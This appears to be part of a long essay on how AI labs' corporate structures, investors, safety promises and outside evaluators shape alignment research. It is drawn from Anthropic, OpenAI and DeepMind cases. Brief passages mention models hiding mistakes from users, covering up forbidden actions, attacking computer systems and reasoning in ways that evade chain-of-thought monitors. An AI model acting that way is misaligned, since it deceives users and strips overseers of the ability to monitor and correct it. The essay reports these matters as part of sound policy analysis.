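Strauss and colleagues would go further when there is evidence that a company has suppressed its findings, requiring it to release internal research after a set time. They recognize that companies might respond by doing less research. This is a serious danger for alignment, because companies would be most likely to stop research that looks for flaws in their own products. A milder rule would make companies disclose which experiments they had run, but not the results. Legal protection for companies that look for problems and report them would also help. Strauss and colleagues use the model of banking, where the law requires banks to report suspicious transactions and protects them from lawsuits for doing so in good faith.

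Strauss and colleagues would combine that protection with tiered access for outsiders. Approved academics would see limited samples of the records from high-risk AI products, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. Companies already collect most of this information to keep their products running. It would be very useful for studying sycophancy or emotional dependence, but less useful for finding out whether a model hides its aims, which may require access to the model's internal workings and to unreleased versions. Labs have legitimate security reasons to limit that kind of access, so researchers would probably have to work on the labs' premises or in a secure facility.

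Who grants access also matters. In the election research, Meta had to approve every experimental design, and the independent observer called this "independence by permission". In an earlier program, academics waited almost two years for Facebook data. After several papers had appeared, the data turned out to be missing nearly half of the users with known political preferences. There is no sign that Facebook left them out on purpose, but the researchers had no way to check. Bak-Coleman and colleagues want independent boards to decide who gets access, and point to the European Union's Digital Services Act, which lays the groundwork for compulsory access to platform data.

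A few journals have refused sponsored work altogether. *New Policy of the Journal of Epidemiology* (Iso, Matsuo and colleagues, 2018) announced that the journal would no longer consider research funded by the tobacco industry. This did little harm to research on smoking, because people without industry funding could study it just as well. A safety journal that refused papers from AI labs would have turned away both the InstructGPT paper and Anthropic's work on deceptive models, and researchers outside the labs could not easily have replaced them. Chesterman and Loy suggest that universities should stop trying to compete with the labs at the frontier and concentrate on judging the quality of research. To do this for alignment, universities would need guaranteed access to frontier models, so that a lab could not withdraw it after an unwelcome result.

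## Legal structures meant to keep investors from deciding

Whoever has the final say at a lab can decide whether it publishes an unwelcome result or delays a product because of one. In an ordinary corporation, stockholders elect the directors and the directors appoint the chief executive, so investors who dislike a costly decision can eventually replace the people who made it. Anthropic and OpenAI are both structured differently. Their legal documents are good evidence of who can overrule whom, but weaker evidence of how anyone would use those powers.

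### What a public benefit corporation requires

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Directors of such a company must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

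Delaware's statute sets no weights for this balance. Directors may not ignore the public altogether, but they can choose almost any value above zero for w, the weight a lab gives to public safety in the earlier invented example. A court will accept a director's decision if the director was informed, had no conflict of interest, and did something that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. Owning the company's stock doesn't by itself count as a conflict. A board would therefore probably be acting lawfully whether it gave up $3 billion in sales to test a model for six more months or released the model at once.

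Only stockholders can enforce the duty, and most of those with enough stock to sue gain when the share price rises. *Can AI Governance Survive the Public Markets*, a blog post by the software firm SoftwareSeni, gives the threshold for a lawsuit as 2% of the stock or $2 million worth. For a listed company the lower figure applies, so about 24,100 shares would be enough at Anthropic's listing price of $83, and plenty of funds own that many. Members of the public cannot sue the directors for getting the balance wrong, and neither can researchers whose projects the company cancelled.

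A public benefit corporation's directors may consider the public's interests, but they are not accountable to the public. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents the trust as a remedy for this weakness. The trust gives people with no financial stake in the company some of the power to elect its directors.

### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 describes five classes of stock. Two carry a share of the profits, and the other three exist only to allocate voting power.

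| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9% of the general vote, however many shares exist | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company that belongs to seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of most directors | No |
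| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Only one Class F share exists, and issuing more stock cannot dilute it. According to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026), any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast its votes. Those four can win a general vote even if every other stockholder opposes them. If the founders cannot reach a majority, which could happen if one left and the other six split evenly, the share's votes follow the split among Class A stockholders, so public investors would decide the matter.

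Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a founder can keep a say in the Class F vote after giving away 98% of their shares. The founders could therefore honor their pledges without losing control, which removes one possible objection to those pledges. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days.

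The trust also has a single share that does not expire. In October its trustees were Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs the think tank CNAS; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. Trustees choose new trustees by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Before choosing a new trustee, they must notify the nominating committee of Anthropic's board. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, sits on that committee. Nasdaq usually requires such committees to be independent, but it exempts Anthropic because the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company", according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

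The board has seven seats. The general vote fills three, so the founders can choose those directors. The trust elects the other four, but one of them needs an additional approval. That seat matters most because without it the trust and the founders have three directors each.

Events in 2026 nearly showed how this would work. In April the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees now formed a majority. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an October post on LessWrong, found that the trust had still not replaced him, which left three directors elected by the trust and three by stockholders. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties if he had no conflict of interest. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston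 answered "Kinda" to the question of whether the trust really elected a majority. That is a fair answer, since for about five months the trust had the right to a board majority but did not have one.

### Can anyone overrule the trust?

Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped design the trust, give the fullest defense of it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They describe an arrangement meant to combine profit with safety, and call it a modest experiment. Under the 2023 terms they describe, trustees could ask for almost any information they reasonably needed, but Anthropic could refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information. The trust had a purpose but no named beneficiaries. Anthropic and large, long-standing groups of stockholders could take the trustees to court to enforce that purpose, but humanity, whom the trust is supposed to help,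 could not.

A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent. Morley and his co-authors call this a failsafe and say that the required majority would grow over time. The AI Lab Watch post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* called it the trust's main flaw, because Anthropic had not shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked.

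Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, consider the same clause from the investors' side and call it a "kill switch". They compare Anthropic with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which kept an independent board to protect its social mission after Unilever bought it in 2000. In their view, these guardians of the mission harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what they were meant to, so Anthropic had good reason to give investors a way to remove its own guardians. Fortune (2026) counts only three companies that have ever given such guardians power over investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Three cases are too few to show that the idea usually fails, but trustees meant to protect safety could also harm it if they forced a foolish decision that weakened a careful lab and left its rivals further ahead.

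The terms have changed since 2023. The LessWrong post found nothing in the September 2026 charter that let stockholders override the trust, and concluded that any such power must be in the unpublished trust agreement. After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. If that is right, Class E stock matters a great deal despite its limited votes, and the power to overrule the trust, once a safeguard for investors, would now belong mainly to founders and employees.

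Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic for as long as they hold the Class F share, and the trust to take over once enough of them have left. At that point the board will also divide into three groups with three-year terms, which will make it slower to replace. He considers the trustees a good governance body but not an AI safety body. None of the four made their name in alignment research, which supports his view. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, is quoted in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) calling the selection of five people for such decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

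### A delayed product

A hypothetical case shows how these powers interact. Suppose Anthropic has a new model ready, but its alignment researchers find that it sometimes hides mistakes from users and want six months to fix the problem. The model would have raised revenue by 10%, so at the revenue rate of the third quarter of 2026, the delay would cost about $3.4 billion.

| Who | Power to force the delay | Power to reverse it |
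|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Yes, unless the board objects | Yes, unless the board objects |
| Board | Yes, by majority vote | Yes, by majority vote |
| Trust | Only by replacing its directors | Only by replacing its directors |
| Four of the seven founders | Only through the three directors they can choose | Only through the three directors they can choose |
| Public stockholders | None | A lawsuit, with poor prospects |
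| Amazon, Google and other partners | None through their shares | None through their shares |
| Employees | Refusing to work on the release | Threatening to leave |

If Dario Amodei supports the delay, investors can do very little about it. The founders' extra votes prevent investors from winning a vote, and a court would probably defer to directors who had studied the risk. Investors can sell their shares, which would lower the price and make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported before the listing that the extra votes were meant to insulate the founders from shareholder pressure.

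If Amodei wanted to release the model anyway, the researchers would need four directors to stop him, and those directors would first have to learn about the problem. The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They could replace the directors they elect, but that would take time, and the new directors would also have to vote for a delay. Under the charter before the listing, Anthropic had to give the trust advance notice of certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. An ordinary product launch is not that kind of step, and Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring executives to defer to the board on releases.

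The structure therefore does much more to protect a cautious chief executive from investors than to restrain an incautious one. It keeps w close to what the founders want, but the founders are investors too. Even if they honor their pledges, each will keep shares worth about $4 billion at the listing price. Class F protects them from other stockholders' demands but doesn't change their own interest in the share price. Anthropic's defenders may think founder control is enough, because the founders left OpenAI partly over how to develop AI and have stayed together since.

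Suppliers have another kind of influence. After the offering, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, all of it nonvoting. Seven companies, including Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of nonvoting stock at the listing. Several of these companies also sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, under contracts that determine when it can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent. Zinner notes that these rights don't show that any supplier has used them to put pressure on Anthropic. But about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fell due in the year after September 2026, whether or not the new model was on sale. The listing and the private sale raised roughly $117 billion in net proceeds, so the company could easily afford one delay of this size, though a long series of them would be harder to pay for.

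### What Anthropic tells its investors

Anthropic warned buyers of its shares that its structure might lead to decisions that hurt its finances, even in the long run, and lower the shares' value. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters report in Ya Libnan, quotes the warning and gives two examples of business that Anthropic had limited or given up. The company restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and chose not to develop image and video generators so that it could use its computing power for "research and safety priorities".

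The warning is legally useful because stockholders who bought shares after reading it will find it harder to complain that a costly safety decision surprised them. The examples are weaker evidence of how much profit Anthropic would give up. Restricting Mythos Preview fits a high w, but releasing a powerful hacking tool could also have exposed the company to lawsuits. Skipping image generation saved computing power for other work, including making Claude more capable, and kept Anthropic out of a crowded market.

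Critics disagree about whether the filing emphasizes risk too much or too little. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing covers little of the risk to everyone else. That complaint applies partly to prospectuses in general, which exist to inform buyers of stock. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and he reads the filing as ruling out much unilateral restraint. Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but would adopt the rest of a plan called "Pacing the Frontier" only if the whole industry did. Protection from investors doesn't make unilateral restraint much easier, because the obstacle is competition from other labs.

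Press coverage of the prospectus has included detailed figures on revenue, computing and votes, but no separate figure for safety research. American accounting rules require companies to report their total research and development expense, but not to say how much of it went to safety or to define safety research consistently from year to year. An investor who wanted Anthropic to spend less on alignment, or a critic of a trustee who wanted it to spend more, would therefore have trouble finding out how much it spends.

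### OpenAI's changes of form

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit with no stockholders. Its founders argued that this would let it focus on benefiting humanity without having to produce a financial return. By 2019 it needed more money for computing than it expected donors to give, so it created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. A $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

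The cap was so high that it hardly limited ordinary commercial motives. An investor who expects a tenfold return behaves much the same whether the maximum is a hundredfold or unlimited. The nonprofit board's control was the more important protection. Investors did not elect the board, and the directors could in principle dismiss the chief executive even if every investor objected.

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as CEO, saying that he had not been "consistently candid". Microsoft, by far the largest investor, had no seat on the board. But it offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept. Many also had money at stake in a planned sale of employee shares that reportedly valued the company at about $86 billion. Four days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced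 Altman's return. Most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

The directors gave way, though nobody had legally overruled them, because a company without its staff would have been worth very little to its mission or to anyone else. The threat that staff would leave for Microsoft was believable because Microsoft had the computing power and, through its contracts, extensive rights to OpenAI's technology. Employees, listed in the table above, therefore have more influence than their legal votes suggest. Those who own shares can defend a lab's principles, but they can also side with the investors.

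The evidence does not show that money defeated safety in this episode, though it is often told that way. An independent review for OpenAI found that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not a concern about AI safety. The directors also explained themselves poorly, and employees might have backed them if they had given a convincing reason. At Elon Musk's trial against OpenAI in 2026, which ended in a verdict against Musk, former directors testified that Altman had misled them. If so, the board had a serious reason to act. It still lost, which suggests that a board acting on a disputed safety finding would need strong staff support.

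### OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary stock, which removed the cap on profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, it kept the right to appoint and remove every director of the company. On paper this gives it more power over the board than Anthropic's trust has, since the trust never elects all the directors.

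OpenAI's rules are also clearer about product releases. The foundation's safety and security committee can order changes to safety procedures and can halt a release, even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Delaware's attorney general also obtained a condition that the company's directors consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions, whereas Anthropic's directors have to balance the two.

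If the invented model with the hidden mistakes belonged to OpenAI, an internal advisory group would assess it and recommend safeguards, and Altman or someone he designated would decide whether to release it. The committee could then block the release without first replacing any directors, and investors could not vote to reverse its decision. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led the early work on RLHF, as a director. He attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

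Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals, which would have reduced the nonprofit to giving out grants. She was less sure about the directors, because many of them serve on both boards and "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation also has a direct financial interest, since halting a release could lower the value of the stake that funds its charitable work, which is worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Fried does not think the restructuring solved the underlying problem. Still, the halting power is an improvement over 2023, because employees have much less reason to revolt when a committee stops one product than when a board fires the chief executive.

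OpenAI does not yet have public stockholders. In June 2026 Fortune described it as racing Anthropic to the stock market, and Anthropic went public first. OpenAI was still raising money privately in November. A listing would not by itself let new stockholders elect directors, as long as the foundation keeps its rights. But it would make it easier for employees to sell their shares, and the daily share price would show everyone at the company how much money a delay had cost them.

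### Google DeepMind inside Alphabet

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, an ordinary listed corporation, and has no trust, foundation or public benefit charter of its own. Its head reports to Alphabet's chief executive. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind had spent years seeking a more independent legal structure before Google ended the talks.

Outside investors can't outvote Alphabet's founders either. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold stock with ten votes a share and together control a majority of the votes. This insulates them from other stockholders, as Class F does for Anthropic's founders, but Alphabet has no public benefit duty. Its directors may still delay a product for safety, and courts would normally accept that the delay protected the company's long-term value. The directors would have a harder time justifying research that they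 expected to help the public while permanently costing the company money.

The defense of this arrangement is that Google can pay for DeepMind out of advertising revenue, so an alignment team there doesn't have to wait for the next fundraising round. Critics can reply that nobody outside the ordinary chain of command has a right to intervene if Alphabet wants a product quickly. Google's history fits both views. It showed its LaMDA chatbot in 2021 but kept it from general release, partly because executives worried about the company's reputation. It then launched Bard within four months of ChatGPT. Google made this change without a stockholder vote forcing it, in response to the success of OpenAI, a competitor controlled by a nonprofit.

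### No rule sets a research budget

The law professors Fan and Nguyen propose requiring AI startups to have a safety committee on the board. OpenAI already has a committee that can halt releases. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. A legal requirement would prevent either company from abolishing its committee and would also cover labs that have never set one up.

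None of the rights in these structures determines how much alignment research a company must do. Anthropic's public benefit fund has a formula, but the fund pays for work outside the company. No such formula covers Anthropic's in-house safety research. Managers decide each year how many people and chips that research gets, and they revisit the decision when a product team runs short of computing power. Anthropic's trustees could object only through the directors they elect. OpenAI's committee could stop the release of a model with a known flaw, but it would depend on researchers to look for the flaw first.

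A charter could go further by reserving a share of computing power for alignment research, requiring the trust's consent before managers cut that share, or letting researchers take a disputed finding directly to the trustees. People would argue about what counts as alignment research, since a lab could meet any fixed share with work like InstructGPT. Even so, cutting long-term research would require an open decision by people who own no stock in the company, whereas now a manager can do it by reassigning chips.

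## Case histories and testimony from inside the labs

Charters and budgets leave managers a lot of discretion, so it matters what they did when research and revenue conflicted. Outsiders know about a handful of these decisions, mostly because somebody resigned, talked to a reporter or published an explanation. The known cases are therefore not a fair sample, because a manager who quietly protects a research team's chips or quietly takes them away makes no news.

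### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led the team. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the problem and committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the work. It said RLHF would not scale to such systems because people would no longer be able to supervise them. The research was valuable mainly for future systems and of little use to ChatGPT's customers.

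The team lasted ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other, and OpenAI reassigned the roughly 25 people who remained. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said it never got close to 20%. The team had an ordinary budget that OpenAI reset every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. The team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas.

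The promise was vague. According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. "Secured to date" also tied the promise to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. If it had 100 chips then and doubled its stock every year, 20 chips would be 5% of the total after two years and 1.25% after four. OpenAI had also promised the compute for work on the problem by many teams, rather than to this team alone. A defender could argue that the company still had three years to keep its word, though it had just closed the team it called its "chief basic research bet", which makes that argument harder to accept. The company did not respond to Kahn's questions.

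Fortune (2024) quoted Leike's explanation for leaving OpenAI. He had disagreed with its leaders about the company's core priorities for "quite some time", and thought safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman and Greg Brockman thanked him and described a different approach, with more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on how to make future ones safe. Researchers with no investors might make the same choice, since systems that don't exist yet are hard to study, but this approach also favors research that helps with the next launch.

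Office politics could explain part of the team's chip shortage. Five of Kahn's sources said it got worse after the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, which Sutskever had supported. Sutskever never came back to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. If so, more of it was probably due to the team's low priority rather than the feud.

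None of these people described an investor asking for cuts. Kahn also does not report how often OpenAI refused product teams' requests, so it is unclear whether Superalignment did worse than other teams. Even so, this is the best-documented case of long-term research losing its compute first when chips run short, as the selection account predicts. It also shows that a public promise means little without a definition, a schedule and somebody outside management who can check it.

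### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was a more detailed promise. It set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and safeguards to match each threshold. If a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic was to pause. The company was in effect promising to act on research like project C, whose results could reduce its sales.

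Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organization GovAI, compares the old and new terms. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It turned some stricter measures, such as protecting its models from theft by foreign governments, into recommendations for the whole industry. It also began publishing nonbinding safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

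Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people thought. A footnote in the original policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second version extended this to cases where a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to stop.

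Anthropic (2026) defended the revision by saying the thresholds were much less clear than it had expected. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, but even a large laboratory trial left the company unsure how dangerous they were. It added that governments had moved slowly and that some of the safeguards planned for later models might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic also mentioned "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider that Firstpost quotes.

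Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year, partly because he felt that the old policy had put "distortive pressures" on Anthropic's assessment of risk. If a team is evenly split on whether a new model has crossed a threshold, and everyone on it knows that a "yes" could stop the company's development for years, the team has a strong reason to find the evidence for "no" more convincing. A promise to stop can therefore make a lab slower to recognize that a model has crossed the threshold.

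I find this a good argument against the old policy, but it is also an unusually direct admission.

A person who helped run Anthropic's safety policy described how the cost of an answer can distort the research meant to produce it.

Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but later came to think it was better than leaving in place a promise that Anthropic would not have followed. Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would rely on arguments that it found reasonable.

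Competition is enough to explain the change. In the race models, a lab takes fewer precautions when its rivals do, whoever owns it. Investors might also have welcomed the revision, since a promise to stop work on the main product is awkward for a company about to sell shares. Anthropic filed for its listing about three months later. But there is no sign that any investor asked for the revision, and Karnofsky had started pushing for it long before. The two motives are hard to separate at Anthropic because the company believes it must stay at the frontier to do useful safety research, so it would count lost market share as a loss for safety too.

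The new goals have had some effect. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met one of them on October 6, almost three months early, by building an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards. However, Anthropic set this goal and judged the result itself, and the work protects a product already on sale. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could instead commit to a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals. That would be a much better test of whether long-term work continues through a busy year.

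### A shorter horizon for interpretability

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break neural networks into understandable parts and fully explain how those parts work together. On December 3, 2026, two weeks after the company's listing, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team now favored research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team would also continue some basic science on how models think.

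Anthropic's leaders had raised hopes for the older program, though nobody had promised to finish it. In an earlier essay, Amodei wrote of the "tantalizing possibility" of understanding AI systems before they became overwhelmingly powerful.

Lindsey's reasons are technical. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while turning its internal activity into readable text is going better. The need is also more urgent, because companies monitor their models partly by reading the reasoning that the models write out, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing anything out. OpenAI has reported a similar decline in its ability to monitor GPT-6 Astra. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside them when they did. Anthropic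 already runs monitors based on this research, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

The shift may also have a commercial explanation. Better monitors make it safer to sell agents that work unsupervised, so the new program has more product value than the old one. But the date of the announcement is weak evidence of pressure from shareholders, because Lindsey describes a change over the past year. Google DeepMind's team had also made a similar shift by December 2025, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, and Anthropic's listing cannot have caused that. Disappointing results from the older methods could explain both decisions, but so could competition. It would help to know whether university groups, which have no products to sell, lost confidence in the older program at the same time.

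The technical explanation looks sufficient here. If Anthropic is right that AI may soon improve itself faster than people can develop safeguards, a researcher who cared only about safety might also choose an 18-month horizon. The risk is that every team makes the same sensible choice and nobody is left working on the harder problem. That risk is smaller for interpretability than for some other fields, because universities can do much of the work on small models.

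### When Anthropic gave up business

The same month it dropped its promise to pause, Anthropic refused to lift its limits on military use of Claude. It wanted assurances that the US government would not use the model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government would not accept any restrictions. In late February 2026 the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth calling the refusal an attempt to "seize veto power" over military operations.

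Anthropic sued, and in August a federal court in California found that one of two parallel designations was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that this ruling still stood in mid-November.

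Giving in would have cost Anthropic less, at least at first. The refusal may have helped it recruit staff or reassure other customers, but the company could hardly have counted on gaining money overall from a fight with its own government. The refusal is therefore fairly good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will give up revenue for a principle.

The dispute is weaker evidence of Anthropic's independence from investors, who never had much reason to object. The company's valuation more than doubled between February and May, mainly because of rapid sales growth. The dispute was also about how a customer may use a finished model, and nobody was asking Anthropic to cancel a research project or suppress a result.

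Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards against biological weapons in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk from its models was low. Karnofsky wrote that more than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The classifiers sometimes blocked legitimate work, and staff had to deal with complaints and requests for exemptions. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would never have built such strong defenses without its policy, and is unsure whether they were worth the effort.

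These cases, along with the delayed release of the first Claude and the restricted access to Mythos Preview, suggest a pattern. Anthropic has accepted setbacks its business could survive, such as losing a customer, annoying some users or selling a model to fewer people, but it withdrew the one promise that could have stopped its whole business. A lab that gives real but limited weight to public safety would behave this way. So would a lab that cared only about public safety but was convinced that pausing does no good unless other labs pause too. The cases so far are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

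### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Outside researchers could in principle settle such questions, but only if the lab lets them see the evidence. METR, an evaluator that takes no money from AI companies, spent August 12 to October 29, 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put in the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyze the data.

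METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that about 80% of the speedup came from AI itself.

Readers can check little of this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, because a list of what speeds up AI research would be valuable to any rival. But a company could give the same reason for withholding embarrassing evidence, and the public has no way to tell whether Anthropic did so.

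METR had partly protected itself by keeping the right to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Redactions mattered less in METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, wrote that the removed passages had no effect on its conclusions.

METR depends on the labs for access, but it has still criticized Anthropic's risk reporting. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the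 company's early warning threshold.

In that second review, a small difference mattered because Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that can compress two years of progress into one. In August the company told the public that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company was less confident in the private version, where it put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private numbers that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

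This is the sort of borderline judgment that Karnofsky worried about. On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. Karnofsky could fairly point out that the company said this once the declaration no longer required it to pause. A critic could answer that Anthropic said it only after an outsider had seen the private figures, and both may be right.

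It is not obvious which answer would have suited Anthropic's investors. Faster progress is alarming for safety but excellent for growth, and the company was two weeks from selling shares. METR's experience does show how much an evaluator depends on being invited back. Anthropic decided what METR could see, what it could publish and whether it could return. METR's bluntness suggests that it has resisted this pressure so far, but an evaluator that gave in might publish reports that look much the same.

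### People who leave

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* reports that he had worked there for four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said.

Giving up the shares is good evidence that Coxon was sincere, but it does not show that he was right, and four months is a short time in which to learn how a large company makes decisions. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, though a warning about the whole industry seems unlikely to raise their value. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, which did not help his case but may be the most useful thing he said. He feared that it would,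 because companies under pressure to race end up cutting corners.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Robinson's criticism is more telling than a general warning because whoever writes the safety reports sees how much time and evidence the company allows for them. But "broken" is hard to check, so Leike's complaint about compute, which five other people confirmed, was more useful.

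Some former employees have testified under oath. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021 and left in 2024 after the company disbanded her team, appeared at Elon Musk's trial against OpenAI. NeuronFeed quotes her as saying that OpenAI had been very focused on research when she arrived and became "more like a product-focused organization". She also said that Microsoft had released GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's safety board had reviewed it. Musk owned a competitor, xAI, so his lawyers had reason to choose witnesses who would hurt OpenAI. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that Campbell conceded under cross-examination that OpenAI's approach to safety was probably better than xAI's.

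On October 8, 2026, Yoshua Bengio urged people who put safety first to leave the frontier labs. The argument for leaving is that their presence makes a lab look responsible and helps it recruit, while managers remain free to ignore them. Superalignment's history supports both sides. Leike and Sutskever were about as senior as safety researchers get, and their team still did not receive its compute. But the team did worse after Sutskever left, which suggests that a well-placed insider makes some difference. Bengio has no job at a frontier lab that could bias his view, but his nonprofit, LawZero, could hire some of the people who took his advice.

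### People who stay and own shares

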